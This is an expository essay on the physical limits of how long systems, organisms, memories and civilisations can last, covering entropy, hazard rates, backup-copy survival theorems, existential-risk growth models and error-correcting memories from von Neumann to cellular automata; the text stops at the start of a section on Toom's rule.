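# Physical limits on how long agents and self-maintaining systems can last

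## What it means for a system to last

Researchers in thermodynamics, information theory, reliability engineering, biology and cosmology all study physical limits on lifetime. The central question is whether a machine, an organism or a mind could last forever. All of them decay unless something repairs them, and repair takes energy, spare parts and somewhere to put waste heat.

Whether a system can last without limit depends on what has to go on existing and what "without limit" means. A boulder, a candle flame and a family can all last, but in different senses. The boulder keeps its atoms, the flame keeps its shape while the gas in it constantly changes, and the family keeps only its line of descent.

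### What persists

*Persistence* is the continued existence of a specified structure, stored message, function or line of descent, whatever happens to the original material. An ancient puzzle, told by the Greek biographer Plutarch and quoted in the teaching page *The Ship of Theseus*, shows why the definition leaves out the material. The Athenians preserved the thirty-oared ship in which the hero Theseus had sailed home, replacing decayed planks with new, stronger ones, and philosophers disagreed about whether it was still the same ship. In 1655 Thomas Hobbes made the puzzle harder by supposing that someone builds a second ship from the discarded planks. Someone who judges by material should say that this second ship is Theseus's, while someone who judges by structure, the arrangement of keel, planks and oars, should choose the repaired ship in the harbour.

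Researchers can study how long a system lasts without deciding which ship is the real Ship of Theseus, the one whose planks were all replaced or the one rebuilt from the old planks. They can ask separately how long the timber lasts and how long its arrangement lasts. The arrangement can last much longer because worn planks can be replaced.

A message can survive more kinds of change than a structure can. A shipwright's drawing could outlast the ships built from it, and a poem remains the same poem when it is reprinted on different paper in a different typeface. A function can survive even a change of design. If a steamer takes over a sailing ferry's route, the ferry service continues even though nothing of the old boat is kept. A line of descent lasts as long as each generation leaves another, even if every member dies.

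Like the ship in the harbour, a living thing persists while its material changes. Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, argues that we therefore can't identify a cell with its material, and that what persists is its organisation, the web of reactions that keep producing one another. Wong, Cleland and colleagues (2023), in *On the roles of function and selection in evolving systems*, extend the point to nonliving things. A star's mix of elements changes over its life and a hurricane takes in new air as it travels, so they conclude that what persists in such cases is a process.

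### Inertness, repair and copying

A rock lasts because matter tends to stay as it is unless it has an easy route to a more stable arrangement. Wong and colleagues call this static persistence. It explains why minerals that formed under the heat and pressure of the Earth's mantle survive at the surface. Similarly, wood does not burst into flame in ordinary air because the reaction needs energy to start. An inert object needs no supplies, but it cannot repair itself if it cracks.

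A flame is the opposite case, because it goes out almost immediately when its fuel or oxygen is cut off. It belongs with the things that last by repair in the sense that fresh burning gas replaces the gas that has burnt, although this isn't repair in the everyday sense.

A living cell repairs itself, and *A Simple Self-Maintaining Metabolic System* (Piedrafita, Montero and colleagues, 2010) models this mathematically in simplified form. In the model, catalysts, the molecules that speed up reactions, constantly break down, and the same reactions make their replacements. The model has a "dead" steady state, in which nothing happens, and a live one, in which production balances loss. It reaches the live state only if it starts with enough of at least one catalyst. Once there, it can recover even if a catalyst disappears completely.

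When a bacterium is frozen at a low enough temperature, its chemistry almost stops. While frozen, it lasts as a rock does, without feeding or repairing itself, and damage accumulates. If the damage is not too great when it thaws, the cell goes back to lasting by repair. How a system lasts therefore depends on what it is doing at the time, and one organism can switch between the two ways.

A software file lasts by being copied. Each copy is a pattern in an inert medium, such as magnetised spots on a disk, and disks eventually fail. The file outlives the disk if someone writes the same pattern onto another disk before then. This carries over no material from the old disk and doesn't require repairing it. Cells also copy themselves when they divide, so a population of bacteria relies on both repair within each cell and copying from one generation to the next.

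Whether a system counts as repairing itself depends on where one draws its boundary. The essay *Imperfect Persistence of Metabolically Active Engines* compares the lifetimes of rocket, jet and car engines without outside repair, because it is unclear where to draw the line once a mechanic may replace parts. A car left alone wears out, but the larger system of car, garage, mechanics and parts suppliers can keep running for a very long time.

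### Self-maintaining systems and agents

A *self-maintaining system* uses energy and materials from outside to repair or replace its own parts. A car is not self-maintaining, because a mechanic does the repairs. A candle flame barely qualifies. Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009), philosophers of biology, describe how the flame keeps the temperature high enough for combustion, vaporises the wax that feeds it, and creates an air current that brings in oxygen and carries off the burnt gas. The flame needs all of these conditions to exist, and it helps to produce each of them.

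Organisms do the same thing with far more machinery. Barandiaran gives a minimal sketch of a protocell, a simple forerunner of the living cell, in three reactions:

A → B + W  
B → C + M  
C + F → 2A

Substance A breaks down into B and waste W. B yields C and a membrane molecule M. C combines with food F to make two units of A, so each cycle produces a surplus of A that can replace what the cell loses. The M molecules form a membrane around the cell. This membrane has to let food in fast enough to keep the cycle going but slowly enough that the cell does not burst. Different parts therefore help keep the system going in different ways. In Mossio and colleagues' view, this distinguishes an organism from a flame.

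The division of labour also makes organisms harder to destroy. Heylighen, Beigi and Busseniers (2022), in *The role of self-maintaining resilient reaction networks in the origin and evolution*, count flames as self-maintaining but much less resilient than life. They attribute the difference to general mechanisms such as negative feedback (a response that counteracts a disturbance), reserves of resources, and alternative pathways to the same product.

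An *agent* is a system that senses its surroundings and acts on them in pursuit of goals. A candle flame melts wax and moves air, but it is not an agent, because no part of it detects that the wax is running low or a draught is coming, and no part adjusts its behaviour to keep it alight. The bacterium *E. coli* has parts that do both. The American Society for Microbiology's *Chemotaxis* explains that receptors in its membrane bind molecules from the surroundings and send signals that alter the rotation of its flagella, the filaments with which it swims. As a result, it tumbles less and holds its course when swimming towards food.

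Some philosophers require more of an agent. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*, require that a system distinguish itself from its surroundings, that it be the active source of what it does, and that it act according to its own norms. A Parkinsonian tremor fails the third condition because it comes from the person but serves no goal. A kitten warming up against its mother fails the second because the mother does the warming. Their full definition also requires an agent's actions to help sustain the processes that make it up, which would make every agent a self-maintaining system.

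That is a defensible view of what agency is at bottom, but it is an awkward one for a study of lifetimes, because it settles by definition part of what one wants to find out. On the broader definition, a robot that people charge and mend is an agent without being self-maintaining, and a flame is self-maintaining without being an agent. One can then ask how long each could last. (An agent's goals may also change while its machinery carries on, and whether it is then the same agent is a further question.)

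### Three senses of "without limit"

Suppose weather wears a millimetre a year off the face of a stone wall. A wall one metre thick lasts up to a thousand years, and one ten metres thick lasts up to ten thousand. Every such wall eventually wears away, but lifetime has *no fixed maximum*, meaning that for any chosen duration, someone can design a system that will probably last that long.

A *chance of lasting forever* is a probability above zero that one system never ends. For example, a space probe that must cross a belt of debris, with even odds of a fatal collision, has a one in two chance of lasting forever if nothing beyond the belt could ever harm it. The example depends on this assumption of perfect safety afterwards, and any serious claim of this kind has to justify it.

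*Endless activity* means an infinite number of computations or experienced moments, rather than infinite clock time. A counter that adds one every year forever is endlessly active, but a counter that stops at a thousand is not, even if it lasts forever.

The answer can differ between these senses. The walls have no fixed maximum lifetime, but they have no chance of standing forever. Suppose the debris belt were worse, destroying 99 probes in 100, and nobody could build a better probe. Each probe would still have a chance of lasting forever, but it would probably not survive the crossing. Endless activity is the strictest requirement, at least for a system that can do only a limited amount in a given time, because the system must exist forever and never stop for good. An argument for one sense therefore doesn't automatically apply to another, though informal discussions of immortality often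 confuse them.

### Entropy and free energy

Things decay largely because there are many more ways to be disordered than ordered. If a tray of a hundred coins, all heads up, is shaken hard, the coins will almost certainly end up mixed. Shaking is equally likely to produce any arrangement, and nearly all arrangements are mixed. Only one has a hundred heads, while about 10²⁹ have fifty heads and fifty tails.

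*Entropy* is a measure of how many microscopic arrangements fit what an observer knows of a system, and so of its disorder. The physicist Schrödinger (1944), in *What is Life?*, gives the formula as

entropy = k log D,

where D measures the disorder of the atoms and k is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. His illustration is a glass of pure water next to a glass of sugared water in a sealed case. At first nothing seems to happen. After a day or so one can see that the pure water is slowly evaporating and condensing on the sugar solution, which in the end overflows, and the process stops only when the sugar has spread through all the liquid. Physicists call that final state, in which nothing further happens, equilibrium. The approach to it can take hours or centuries, so a thing that looks permanent may only be slow.

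Under the second law of thermodynamics, the total entropy of an isolated system, one that exchanges neither energy nor matter with anything else, tends to increase and does not fall. One part can become more orderly if another part becomes more disorderly by at least as much, as happens whenever water freezes. The change in entropy is the heat transferred divided by the absolute temperature at which it flows. A gram of water freezing at 0 °C gives off 334 joules of heat, so its entropy falls by 1.22 joules per kelvin. If the air around it is at −10 °C, the same heat raises the air's entropy by 1.27 joules per kelvin, so the total entropy rises even though the ice is more orderly than the water was.

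*Free energy* is the part of a system's energy that can do useful work. A small engine can run on the temperature difference between a hot brick and a cold one. Once the bricks have touched long enough to reach the same temperature, they hold as much total energy as before but can no longer run the engine. *Dissipation* is the conversion of free energy into waste heat, which raises total entropy.

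Schrödinger applied this to organisms, which he said feed on "negative entropy". Every process in a living body produces entropy, and if that entropy stayed there, the body would drift towards equilibrium, which is death. The body stays alive by taking in highly ordered matter as food and returning it in a degraded state. Plants get most of their order from sunlight.

Physicists objected to the phrase, and Schrödinger conceded in a later note that he would have written about free energy instead if physicists had been his audience. He also accepted his colleague Francis Simon's point that order alone does not make something food, since coal together with the oxygen to burn it is also highly ordered, and nobody can live on coal. Schrödinger now agreed that the energy in food matters too, partly because it replaces the heat that a body constantly gives off. Losing that heat is how the body gets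 rid of the entropy it produces. An organism therefore needs a way to shed entropy as well as a supply of free energy, and so does anything else that lasts by repair. According to Wong and colleagues, an object that persists statically, such as a rock, dissipates energy only while it forms, whereas a flame or a cell has to dissipate energy for as long as it exists.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, define survival through entropy, treating a system as maintaining its existence to the extent that it keeps itself in a low-entropy state. This definition applies to any physical system, but it is too coarse for a stored message. Overwriting one file on a disk with another destroys the first message but may leave the disk as orderly as before.

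### Noise and hazard

*Noise* is random disturbance that changes the state of a system's parts. Heat alone causes it, because the molecules of anything warm are in constant random motion. The American Physical Society recounts a 1962 lecture in which Richard Feynman described a tiny paddle wheel in a fluid, which turns because molecules keep striking it at random. Such collisions are too weak to move the wheel of a paddle steamer, but a part of a cell or a memory chip can be small enough for them to disturb it. Noise can also come from radiation, as when a stray particle flips a bit in a computer.

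Noise acts on a system's parts. To describe the fate of the whole system, engineers use the *hazard rate*, the probability per unit of time that a system still in existence is destroyed. Electropedia, the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, also lists it as the "force of mortality". At a hazard rate of 1% a year, about 1% of the surviving systems are destroyed each year, so some can still exist after a hundred years. *Hazard Function*, from the engineers' professional association IEEE, gives the general rule that the probability of surviving to time t is exp(−H(t)), where H(t) is the hazard added up from the start until t. At a steady 1% a year, H reaches 1 after a century, and the chance of surviving that long is about 37%.

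Hazard rates are seldom constant over a whole lifetime. IEEE's *Failure Rate* describes the "bathtub curve" of manufactured goods, in which the rate is high at first, while defective units fail, then stays low and roughly constant, and finally rises as fatigue and corrosion accumulate. Electropedia's definition covers only items that nobody repairs. For a self-maintaining system, destruction means damage that the system can no longer repair. Whether its hazard rate must rise with age depends on how well repair keeps pace with damage.

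## The probability of surviving forever

A familiar argument against immortality is that every physical system has some chance of being destroyed each year, and over enough years even a tiny chance becomes a near certainty. Sandberg and Armstrong (2012), in *Indefinite survival through backup copies*, begin with an extreme form of this argument. Technology can reduce or remove many risks, but no finite protection covers all the damage that random fluctuations can do. For example, given enough time, a person's head would jump away from the body by quantum tunnelling, in which particles cross barriers they lack the energy to climb.

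If a system survives each year with probability p, it survives n years with probability pⁿ, which shrinks towards zero for any p below 1. The probability of surviving forever is therefore zero, as Eubanks (2008) points out in *Survival Strategies*. But this conclusion assumes that the yearly risk never drops below some fixed level, and it may not hold if the risk keeps falling towards zero. The argument also treats the system as a single object with a single fate, which is wrong for anything that exists in several copies.

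### Total hazard

Let S(t) be the probability that a system still exists at time t, and h(t) its hazard rate at that time. To exist a short interval dt later, the system has to reach t and then get through the interval, which it does with probability 1 − h(t)dt. So S(t + dt) = S(t)(1 − h(t)dt), which means that S falls at the rate h(t)S(t). Starting from S(0) = 1, the solution is the engineers' survival rule:

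S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ h(u) du).

If the total hazard (the integral) grows without limit over time, the survival probability S(t) goes to zero. If it levels off at a finite value H, the system has a probability e^(−H) of lasting forever.

A system with a constant hazard of one in a million per year has a half-life of about 693,000 years and an average lifetime of a million years. Its total hazard grows without limit, so its chance of lasting forever is zero. Making the system a thousand times safer makes its half-life a thousand times longer, but its chance of lasting forever is still zero. If engineers could build systems with ever lower constant hazards, there would be no fixed maximum lifetime, as with ever thicker stone walls, but none of those systems would have any chance of lasting forever.

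Suppose the hazard falls with age as h = 1/(1+t), with t in years. The total hazard by time t is ln(1+t), which grows slowly but without limit, so each system is certain to fail eventually. The probability of surviving to time t is S(t) = 1/(1+t). Half of all such systems fail in the first year, one in a hundred reaches 99 years, and about one in a million reaches a million years. The average lifetime, which is the area under the survival curve, is infinite because the rare survivors last so long.

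The hazard rate of a group can fall even when nothing in the group is getting safer. Suppose each machine in a batch has its own constant hazard rate, and these rates follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1 a year. After t years, the hazard rate of the batch is exactly 1/(1+t) a year. It falls because the weaker machines tend to fail first, as at the start of the bathtub curve.

Standard probability theory assigns zero probability to surviving forever, both under a constant hazard, like that of a radioactive atom decaying, and under hazards that fall from 1/2 to 1/3 to 1/4 and so on. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) distinguishes such cases using infinitesimals, which are numbers above zero but smaller than any ordinary positive number. It gives survival under the falling hazards a larger infinitesimal probability than survival under the constant one, though both are zero for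 practical purposes.

The result changes if the hazard falls slightly faster. If h = c/(1+t)², the total hazard over all time is c, and the chance of lasting forever is e^(−c), which is about 37% for c = 1 and 90% for c = 0.1. The hazard is above zero at every moment, so the fact that risk never disappears doesn't prove that everything must end. A system with h = 1/(1+t) starts with the same hazard as one with c = 1, but after ten years its hazard is 1/11 a year rather than 1/121, and this slower decline reduces its chance of lasting forever to zero.

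The essay *What is existential security* quotes an example from the philosopher Toby Ord. If the risk of human extinction were 1% this century and fell by a tenth each century after that (0.9%, 0.81% and so on), the chance of never going extinct would be about 90.46%. The risks add up to 10%, so the formula for continuous time gives nearly the same result, e^(−0.1), or 90.48%. Eubanks expresses such cases in "years at risk", the time at the starting risk that would be as dangerous as eternity at the falling one. In Ord's example, it is about ten centuries.

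### Copies that fail independently

Something has to keep lowering the hazard, and Eubanks considers a single intelligent system that might do this by learning to predict its surroundings better and better. A single unforeseen danger can destroy it, and if it can rewrite its own program, it may become a danger to itself. Alan Turing proved that no general method can determine, for every program, whether it will halt. Eubanks concludes from this that no general method can determine whether a self-modifying robot will eventually destroy itself. The conclusion doesn't imply that any particular robot will destroy itself, and Eubanks accepts that engineers may still be able to verify particular designs.

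Eubanks considers keeping many copies the more robust strategy. Suppose a hard drive has an even chance of failing each year. Its owner adds one drive a year, keeps each in a separate place, and rebuilds any that fail from the others. In year n the data are lost only if all n drives fail, which has probability 1/2ⁿ. The chance that the data last forever is about 29%.

This scheme needs a billion drives after a billion years. Sandberg and Armstrong prove that far fewer will do. In their model, each copy fails with probability µ in each period, independently of the others, and the survivors replace the lost copies before the next period begins. With N(t) copies in period t, the chance of losing them all at once is µ^N(t), so the chance of lasting forever is

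P = (1 − µ^N(1)) × (1 − µ^N(2)) × (1 − µ^N(3)) × …

As long as no factor is zero, P is above zero exactly when the sum µ^N(1) + µ^N(2) + µ^N(3) + … is finite. Their theorem is that the sum is finite if N(t) = log_a(t), for any a between 1 and 1/µ. The proof rewrites µ^(log_a t) as t^(log_a µ). When a is smaller than 1/µ, the exponent log_a µ is below −1, and adding up t raised to any fixed power below −1 gives a finite total. (The same threshold separates the hazards 1/(1+t) and c/(1+t)².)

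If µ = 0.1 and a = 5, the exponent is about −1.43, so the sum is finite. After a billion periods, the formula requires log₅(10⁹), or about 13 copies.

The formula as written gives no copies in the first period, because the logarithm of 1 is zero. This makes the first factor zero, and therefore the whole product. Sandberg and Armstrong check only that the sum is finite. They also allow rounding the count down to a whole number, which with a = 5 would mean no copies for the first four periods. Adding one copy in every period fixes both problems.

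There is then one copy in periods 1 to 4, two in periods 5 to 24, three in periods 25 to 124, and so on. Each stage lasts five times as long as the one before it, at a tenth of the risk per period, so it contributes about half as much hazard. The total hazard is roughly 0.82, which gives about a 44% chance of lasting forever. Starting with three copies instead of one and adding more on the same schedule raises that chance to about 99%. This requires 15 copies after a billion periods. With a = 10, each stage would last ten times as long as the one before it, at a tenth of the risk per period, so every stage would add the same hazard and the total would be infinite.

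No fixed number of copies is enough to guarantee any chance of surviving forever. A thousand copies with µ = 0.1 would last about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ periods on average, but the risk that they all fail in the same period is constant, so this is certain to happen eventually.

Sandberg and Armstrong also work out how fast the survivors must multiply, and here their formula appears to contain a slip. They define R as the factor by which the survivors must multiply to reach the next period's target, and give it as

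R = log_a(n+1) / (µ log_a(n)),

which falls towards 1/µ. But µ is the fraction of copies that fail, and the copies available for copying are the fraction 1 − µ that survive. With 1 − µ in place of µ, R falls towards 1/(1 − µ). For µ = 0.1 the published formula has every survivor turning into ten copies each period, while the corrected one gives about 1.11, meaning that nine survivors between them produce one extra. The published version would also make safer copies need more copying, which cannot be right. The theorem doesn't depend on this formula, and the correction makes the scheme cheaper whenever µ is below one half.

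They are also too pessimistic about falling risks. If the risk per copy declines as kt^(−α), with α below 1, a fixed number of copies can have a nonzero chance of surviving forever. All N copies fail in the same period with probability kᴺt^(−αN), and the sum of these probabilities over all periods is finite whenever N is greater than 1/α. If each copy's risk falls as one over the square root of time, three copies are enough. They conclude instead that the number of copies must grow logarithmically, because they rescale time to make the risk constant. This lengthens the periods, so copies lost at widely separated times are counted as lost together, even though the survivors would have replaced each one long before the next failure.

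The speed of replacement matters a great deal in practice. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026), a study of keeping people alive in space, considers two independent units that each fail once in ten years on average. The pair stops working only if one unit fails while the other is under repair. This happens about once in 2,600 years if repairs take seven days, and about once in 18,000 years if they take one day. The average repair time can be misleading, though, because a few very long repairs can account for most of the danger.

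### Risks that copies share

All of these results assume that the copies fail independently. Eubanks calls this a strong assumption, and Sandberg and Armstrong call independence a very hard problem in practice. For example, one fire can destroy two backups kept in the same building. Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, recommends isolating copies in different "failure domains", meaning places or systems that a single fault won't bring down together. It adds that record keepers must guard against loss and also against corruption, which error-correcting memories are designed to fix.

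Partial correlation between copies weakens the theorem surprisingly little. Sandberg and Armstrong give a toy example in which a fraction r of the copies always live or die together and the rest are independent. Because the linked copies count as one, the group needs more than (N − 1)/(1 − r) members to be as safe as N independent copies. If nine copies in ten are linked, about 120 copies are as safe as 13 independent ones, and the number needed still grows only logarithmically. Even if correlation meant squaring the number of copies, 169 would be enough after a billion periods.

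A *common-mode risk*, one that can destroy all copies at once, is much more damaging. If its yearly probability never falls below some fixed ε, the chance of surviving n years is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, however many copies there are, and the original argument for certain death applies again. Eubanks's example is a giant comet hitting the planet. Suppose such an event has a one in a hundred million chance of happening each year. With µ = 0.1, the chance that eight copies all fail by coincidence is also one in a hundred million, and with 13 copies it is one in ten trillion. Extra copies beyond the first eight or nine therefore hardly help, and the half-life of the whole collection stays at about 69 million years.

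Some common-mode risks come from the copying system itself, which may overlook a dead copy or install a faulty replacement. Sandberg and Armstrong propose running several independent copying systems, with a higher-level system that replaces any that break, and adding levels very slowly. They concede that the systems could still share design flaws, and that outside events would still strike everything. They expect common-mode risks to dominate in reality. I see no reason in the model to doubt this, since nothing in it would make such risks decline.

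Copies that differ from one another offer some protection. Eubanks illustrates this with a game in which acting on odd-numbered turns is safe until turn 999, when it is fatal. Identical players who have all learned that odd turns are safe die together. In a varied population, some players happen not to act on that turn, and their descendants restore the population. Living things have reduced their risk in this way by diversifying across very different habitats, though they still share one planet.

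Making more copies can also increase the risk. Sandberg and Armstrong mention that a large collection of backups might attract terrorists. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) models a worse case, in which every member of a growing group has the means to end the civilisation. If a civilisation had an even chance of lasting 600 years with a fixed number of such members, it would have an even chance of lasting only about 190 years if their number grew by 1% a year. Adding people or machines therefore helps only if each addition provides more protection than danger.

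### Room for more copies

Light speed limits how fast the number of copies can grow. After time t, copies that set out from one place lie within a sphere of radius ct, where c is now the speed of light. Each copy needs some matter or energy, so Sandberg and Armstrong conclude that their number can grow at most as t³. This is much faster than logarithmic growth, so the limit still allows the growth the theorem requires. But distance slows repair. A settlement ten light years from its neighbours is safe from most disasters that strike them, but they need at least ten years to learn of its loss and longer to replace it.

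The accelerating expansion of the universe is a more serious obstacle, because it eventually puts distant galaxies out of reach. Once a civilisation can obtain no more material, the number of copies stops growing, and if the risk per copy is constant, the chance of lasting forever drops to zero. Even a hundred copies with µ = 0.1 would still last about 10¹⁰⁰ periods on average. Sandberg and Armstrong worry more that matter may become too unstable to store information, which they call the ultimate common-mode risk.

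The expansion of the universe could also help. Edge's *The Longevity Factor* considers "death bubbles", regions where empty space has collapsed into a different state and which destroy everything as they spread. The same bubble could never destroy two civilisations that were far enough apart, because expansion would carry them beyond each other's cosmic horizon. But another bubble would eventually form within each horizon, so the survivors would have to keep dividing and moving apart. They could not restore one another after a loss, as the copying theorem requires.

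### Whether a civilisation's total hazard could be finite

For human civilisation, the dispute is about whether the risk of an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or equally permanent ruin, will fall fast enough. The astronomer Carl Sagan suggested that humanity is passing through a "time of perils", in which its power has outgrown its wisdom. Getting through this period would not by itself give humanity a chance of lasting forever, because if the risk then stayed constant at a low level, the yearly risks would still add up to infinity. *What is existential security* notes that a low constant risk may be good enough if the future has an end anyway. At one in 100 trillion a year, the risk over a trillion years is only about 1%.

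*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) gives an economic reason to expect the hazard rate to keep falling. In its main model, technology makes society both richer and more dangerous, and a planner decides how much consumption to give up for safety. While people are poor, extra consumption is worth the risk. As they grow richer, extra consumption matters less and survival matters more, so the planner spends more on safety, and the hazard rate rises and then falls.

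The hazard falls fast enough only if a parameter γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value, is above 1. It then falls exponentially, so the total hazard over all time is finite. At γ = 1 it falls in proportion to 1/t, and below 1 it settles at a constant level, and in both cases catastrophe is certain. These outcomes match the three hazards worked out earlier. With γ = 1.5 and a present hazard of 0.1% a year, their simulation gives civilisation about a 65% chance of surviving all the risks in the model. They chose some of the other values to make the illustration clear, so the figure isn't a forecast.

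The model also assumes that a society can always reduce the hazard by holding consumption steady and putting all further growth into safety. Without that assumption, catastrophe is unavoidable unless consumption falls to zero. The model further assumes that the planner chooses optimally, which real governments may not do. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example of what can go wrong. Safety measures multiply the hazard by 1/(1+t)² on a fixed schedule, while technology multiplies it by (1+t)ᵏ. If k is below 1, the total hazard over all time is finite. If faster technological progress raises k above 1, the total becomes infinite and the chance of surviving forever falls to zero.

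*High risk, low reward*, a philosophical critique of the time-of-perils idea, raises similar doubts. Safety is a global public good, which countries tend to underfund because each would rather leave the cost to others. Safety technologies can also be dangerous, since equipment for deflecting asteroids could direct them towards the Earth. The paper also objects that an earlier version of Aschenbrenner's model attributed the risk to consumption, while most people who fear catastrophe blame technology. *Existential risk and growth deep dive 2* adds that survival in that version depends on parameters for which there is little evidence. In the 2024 model, technology can raise the hazard directly, which addresses the objection about consumption, but survival still depends on good policy and favourable parameters.

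A civilisation that settles other planets is in effect making copies of itself, and as with other copies, a shared cause could destroy them all. *High risk, low reward* accepts that settlements would protect against asteroids and supervolcanoes. But it cites Ord's estimates that existential risk over the next century is one in ten thousand from natural causes and one in six overall, so most of the risk comes from other sources. Ord considers the risk from misaligned AI, whose goals conflict with those of humans, almost perfectly correlated between planets. *Space settlement and the time of perils* questions this because a sender alone is not enough to transmit such a system to another planet. If that is right, distance would turn part of the shared risk into separate risks for each planet.

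Stopping technological development wouldn't guarantee survival either. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), which models loss of control over AI, distinguishes "state hazard", the danger from a capability that already exists, from "step hazard", the danger of advancing to a new one. A pause removes step hazard while it lasts, but the risk from state hazard continues to accumulate. A permanent halt at any level with a constant, nonzero state hazard therefore makes eventual catastrophe certain. In the revised *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate that minimises total risk is typically above zero and may be high. Nobody has measured how much safety research lowers the hazard.

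A finite total hazard is harder to achieve when there are several threats, because their hazards add, and a single threat with an infinite total hazard makes the end certain. *Universal Doomsday* (2013) assumes complete ignorance about each threat, so the fraction of civilisations that survive it is equally likely to be any value from zero to one. The average chance of surviving one threat is then a half, and the average chance of surviving ten independent threats is less than one in a thousand. These figures depend on the assumption of ignorance, but the chances of surviving independent threats multiply whatever their values.

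Natural disasters may be such a threat. Trammell and Aschenbrenner leave them out of their 65%, citing an estimate that their risk is below one in 870,000 a year. If the risk stayed at that ceiling, humanity's half-life would be about 600,000 years even without any man-made dangers. A long safe record also could not prove that the hazard will keep falling. The formula in *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* implies that a thousand independent years of operation without a catastrophe would show, with 95% confidence, only that a constant hazard is below about 0.3% a year.

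## Whether a finite memory can hold information forever

The copying schemes in the last section assume that a failed copy is visibly gone, so that any survivor can replace it. Stored information is harder to protect because a flipped bit looks as valid as a correct one. If two copies disagree, nothing in them shows which is wrong. *Error correction* stores information redundantly, so that a system can detect damaged parts and restore them from the rest. This can greatly extend the *memory lifetime*, the typical time before the stored message becomes unrecoverable. But a memory of fixed size eventually loses the message if noise can flip every part of it.

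### Why every finite memory forgets

Suppose a memory holds one bit, and noise flips it with probability p at each step. The effect is the same as if, with probability 2p at each step, the result of a fair coin toss replaced the bit, since half of the tosses would leave it unchanged. After a toss, the bit holds no information about its earlier values. The chance that no toss has happened in t steps is (1 − 2p)^t, which is also the correlation between the bit and its original value. With p = 0.01, the correlation falls to about 0.13 after 100 steps and 0.01 after 228. At that point, someone who read the bit to learn its original value would be right only 50.5% of the time. The mathematician John von Neumann derived the same formula for a simple memory circuit in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1952).

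The argument extends to n bits, whatever rule the memory uses to correct itself between steps. With probability (2p)ⁿ, coin tosses replace all n bits in the same step, leaving no information from which the rule could restore them. For 41 bits and p = 0.01, this happens about once in 5 × 10⁶⁹ steps. The chance is the same at every step, so it is certain to happen eventually. Most memories fail much sooner, in less drastic ways.

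Mathematicians call such a system a finite Markov chain: it has finitely many states, and the probabilities of its next state depend only on its present one. Gács (2023), in *Probabilistic cellular automata with Andrei Toom*, gives the general condition for forgetting. If there is some fixed number of steps in which the chain can go from any state to any state, including itself, then it converges to the same distribution of states wherever it starts. A memory that started with a 0 then becomes statistically indistinguishable from one that started with a 1.

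The argument assumes that noise can change every part in both directions. In a model that O. N. Stavskaya simulated in Moscow in the 1960s, sick cells can recover by chance, but a healthy cell falls ill only if its right-hand neighbour is sick, so a row of all healthy cells stays healthy forever. The argument also assumes a fixed number of parts. A memory that keeps adding copies can avoid its conclusion, even if the number of copies grows only logarithmically, as in the last section.

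### Voting among copies

The simplest error-correcting code is the repetition code, which stores N copies of the same bit. Suppose that in each round noise flips each copy with probability p, after which a perfect voter resets all the copies to the majority value. The message is lost only if more than half of the copies flip in the same round. The probability of this is at most

[4p(1 − p)]^(N/2).

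With p = 0.01, this bound is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ per round for 21 copies and 2 × 10⁻²⁹ for 41. The exact probabilities are lower, about 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ and 2 × 10⁻³¹. Either way, adding 20 copies makes the lifetime about 10¹⁴ times longer. At one round per second, 21 copies would last about a billion years on average.

The votes have to be frequent. If a vote were held only once every 100 rounds, each copy would have a 43% chance of being wrong by then, and a vote among 21 copies would fail more than a quarter of the time. *Reliable Cellular Automata with Self-Organization* (Gács, 2018) makes the same point about computers. Running two and comparing their results from time to time doesn't help, because both will probably have gone wrong between comparisons, so correction has to be built into every part.

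### Circuits built from unreliable parts

A real voter also makes mistakes. In lectures published in 1956, von Neumann asked whether a circuit can work reliably if every component sometimes fails. A circuit can't be more reliable than the component that produces its final output, so the best possible result is to stop errors from accumulating.

Von Neumann considered a gate that outputs the majority of three inputs but gives the wrong output with probability ε. If each input is independently wrong with probability η, at least two of them are wrong with probability 3η² − 2η³. The output is then wrong with probability

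η′ = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³).

With ε = 0.01 and inputs that are wrong 20% of the time, successive layers of such gates reduce the error to 11%, 4.4%, 1.6% and then 1.1%, close to its final level of 1.03%. This works only if ε is below 1/6. Above that, the error rises towards 50% with each layer, and the output ends up unrelated to the message.

The formula assumes that the three inputs fail independently, so they must come from three separate circuits. Each of those circuits needs three more for its own inputs, so the number triples with every step. A calculation 160 steps long would need 3¹⁶⁰, or about 2 × 10⁷⁶, components, which von Neumann put at slightly more than the number of electrons in the universe.

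His practical solution was to carry each message on a bundle of N wires. If nearly all the wires are on, the message is "yes", and if nearly all are off, it is "no". Gates that compute with these bundles can increase the share of wrong wires, so a "restoring organ" follows them. It shuffles the wires and takes majority votes among groups of three. If 21% of the wires entering it are wrong, only about 12% of those leaving it are wrong, not counting new faults. The shuffling matters because wires that have inherited the same error would otherwise be grouped together.

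For circuits built from a standard two-input gate, von Neumann calculated that this works if each gate fails less than 1.07% of the time. At higher failure rates, the risk of malfunction stays above a fixed level however large the bundles are. With gates that fail 0.5% of the time, he estimated the chance of a malfunction per operation at 2.7% for bundles of 1,000 wires, 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ for 10,000 and 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁹ for 20,000. (A later editor's recalculation gives values up to about three times larger.) A computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes that had to run for eight hours between errors would need bundles of about 14,000 wires. Making the bundles a quarter larger would make the computer about 1,600 times more reliable.

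The threshold depends on the design. *Noise threshold for universality of 2-input gates* (Unger, 2007) completed a proof that the exact threshold is about 8.9% for formulas, which are circuits that use each intermediate result only once. Von Neumann's shuffling also requires wires that connect distant parts of the circuit. A memory is harder to build if each part touches only its neighbours.

### Toom's rule

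Researchers study such memories as cellular automata, which are grids of cells that all update by the same rule, using only the states of nearby cells. To store one bit, they set every cell to 0 or every cell to 1, and later read the majority value. Noise keeps creating islands of wrong cells. On a large grid some will be large, so the rule has to remove islands of every size.

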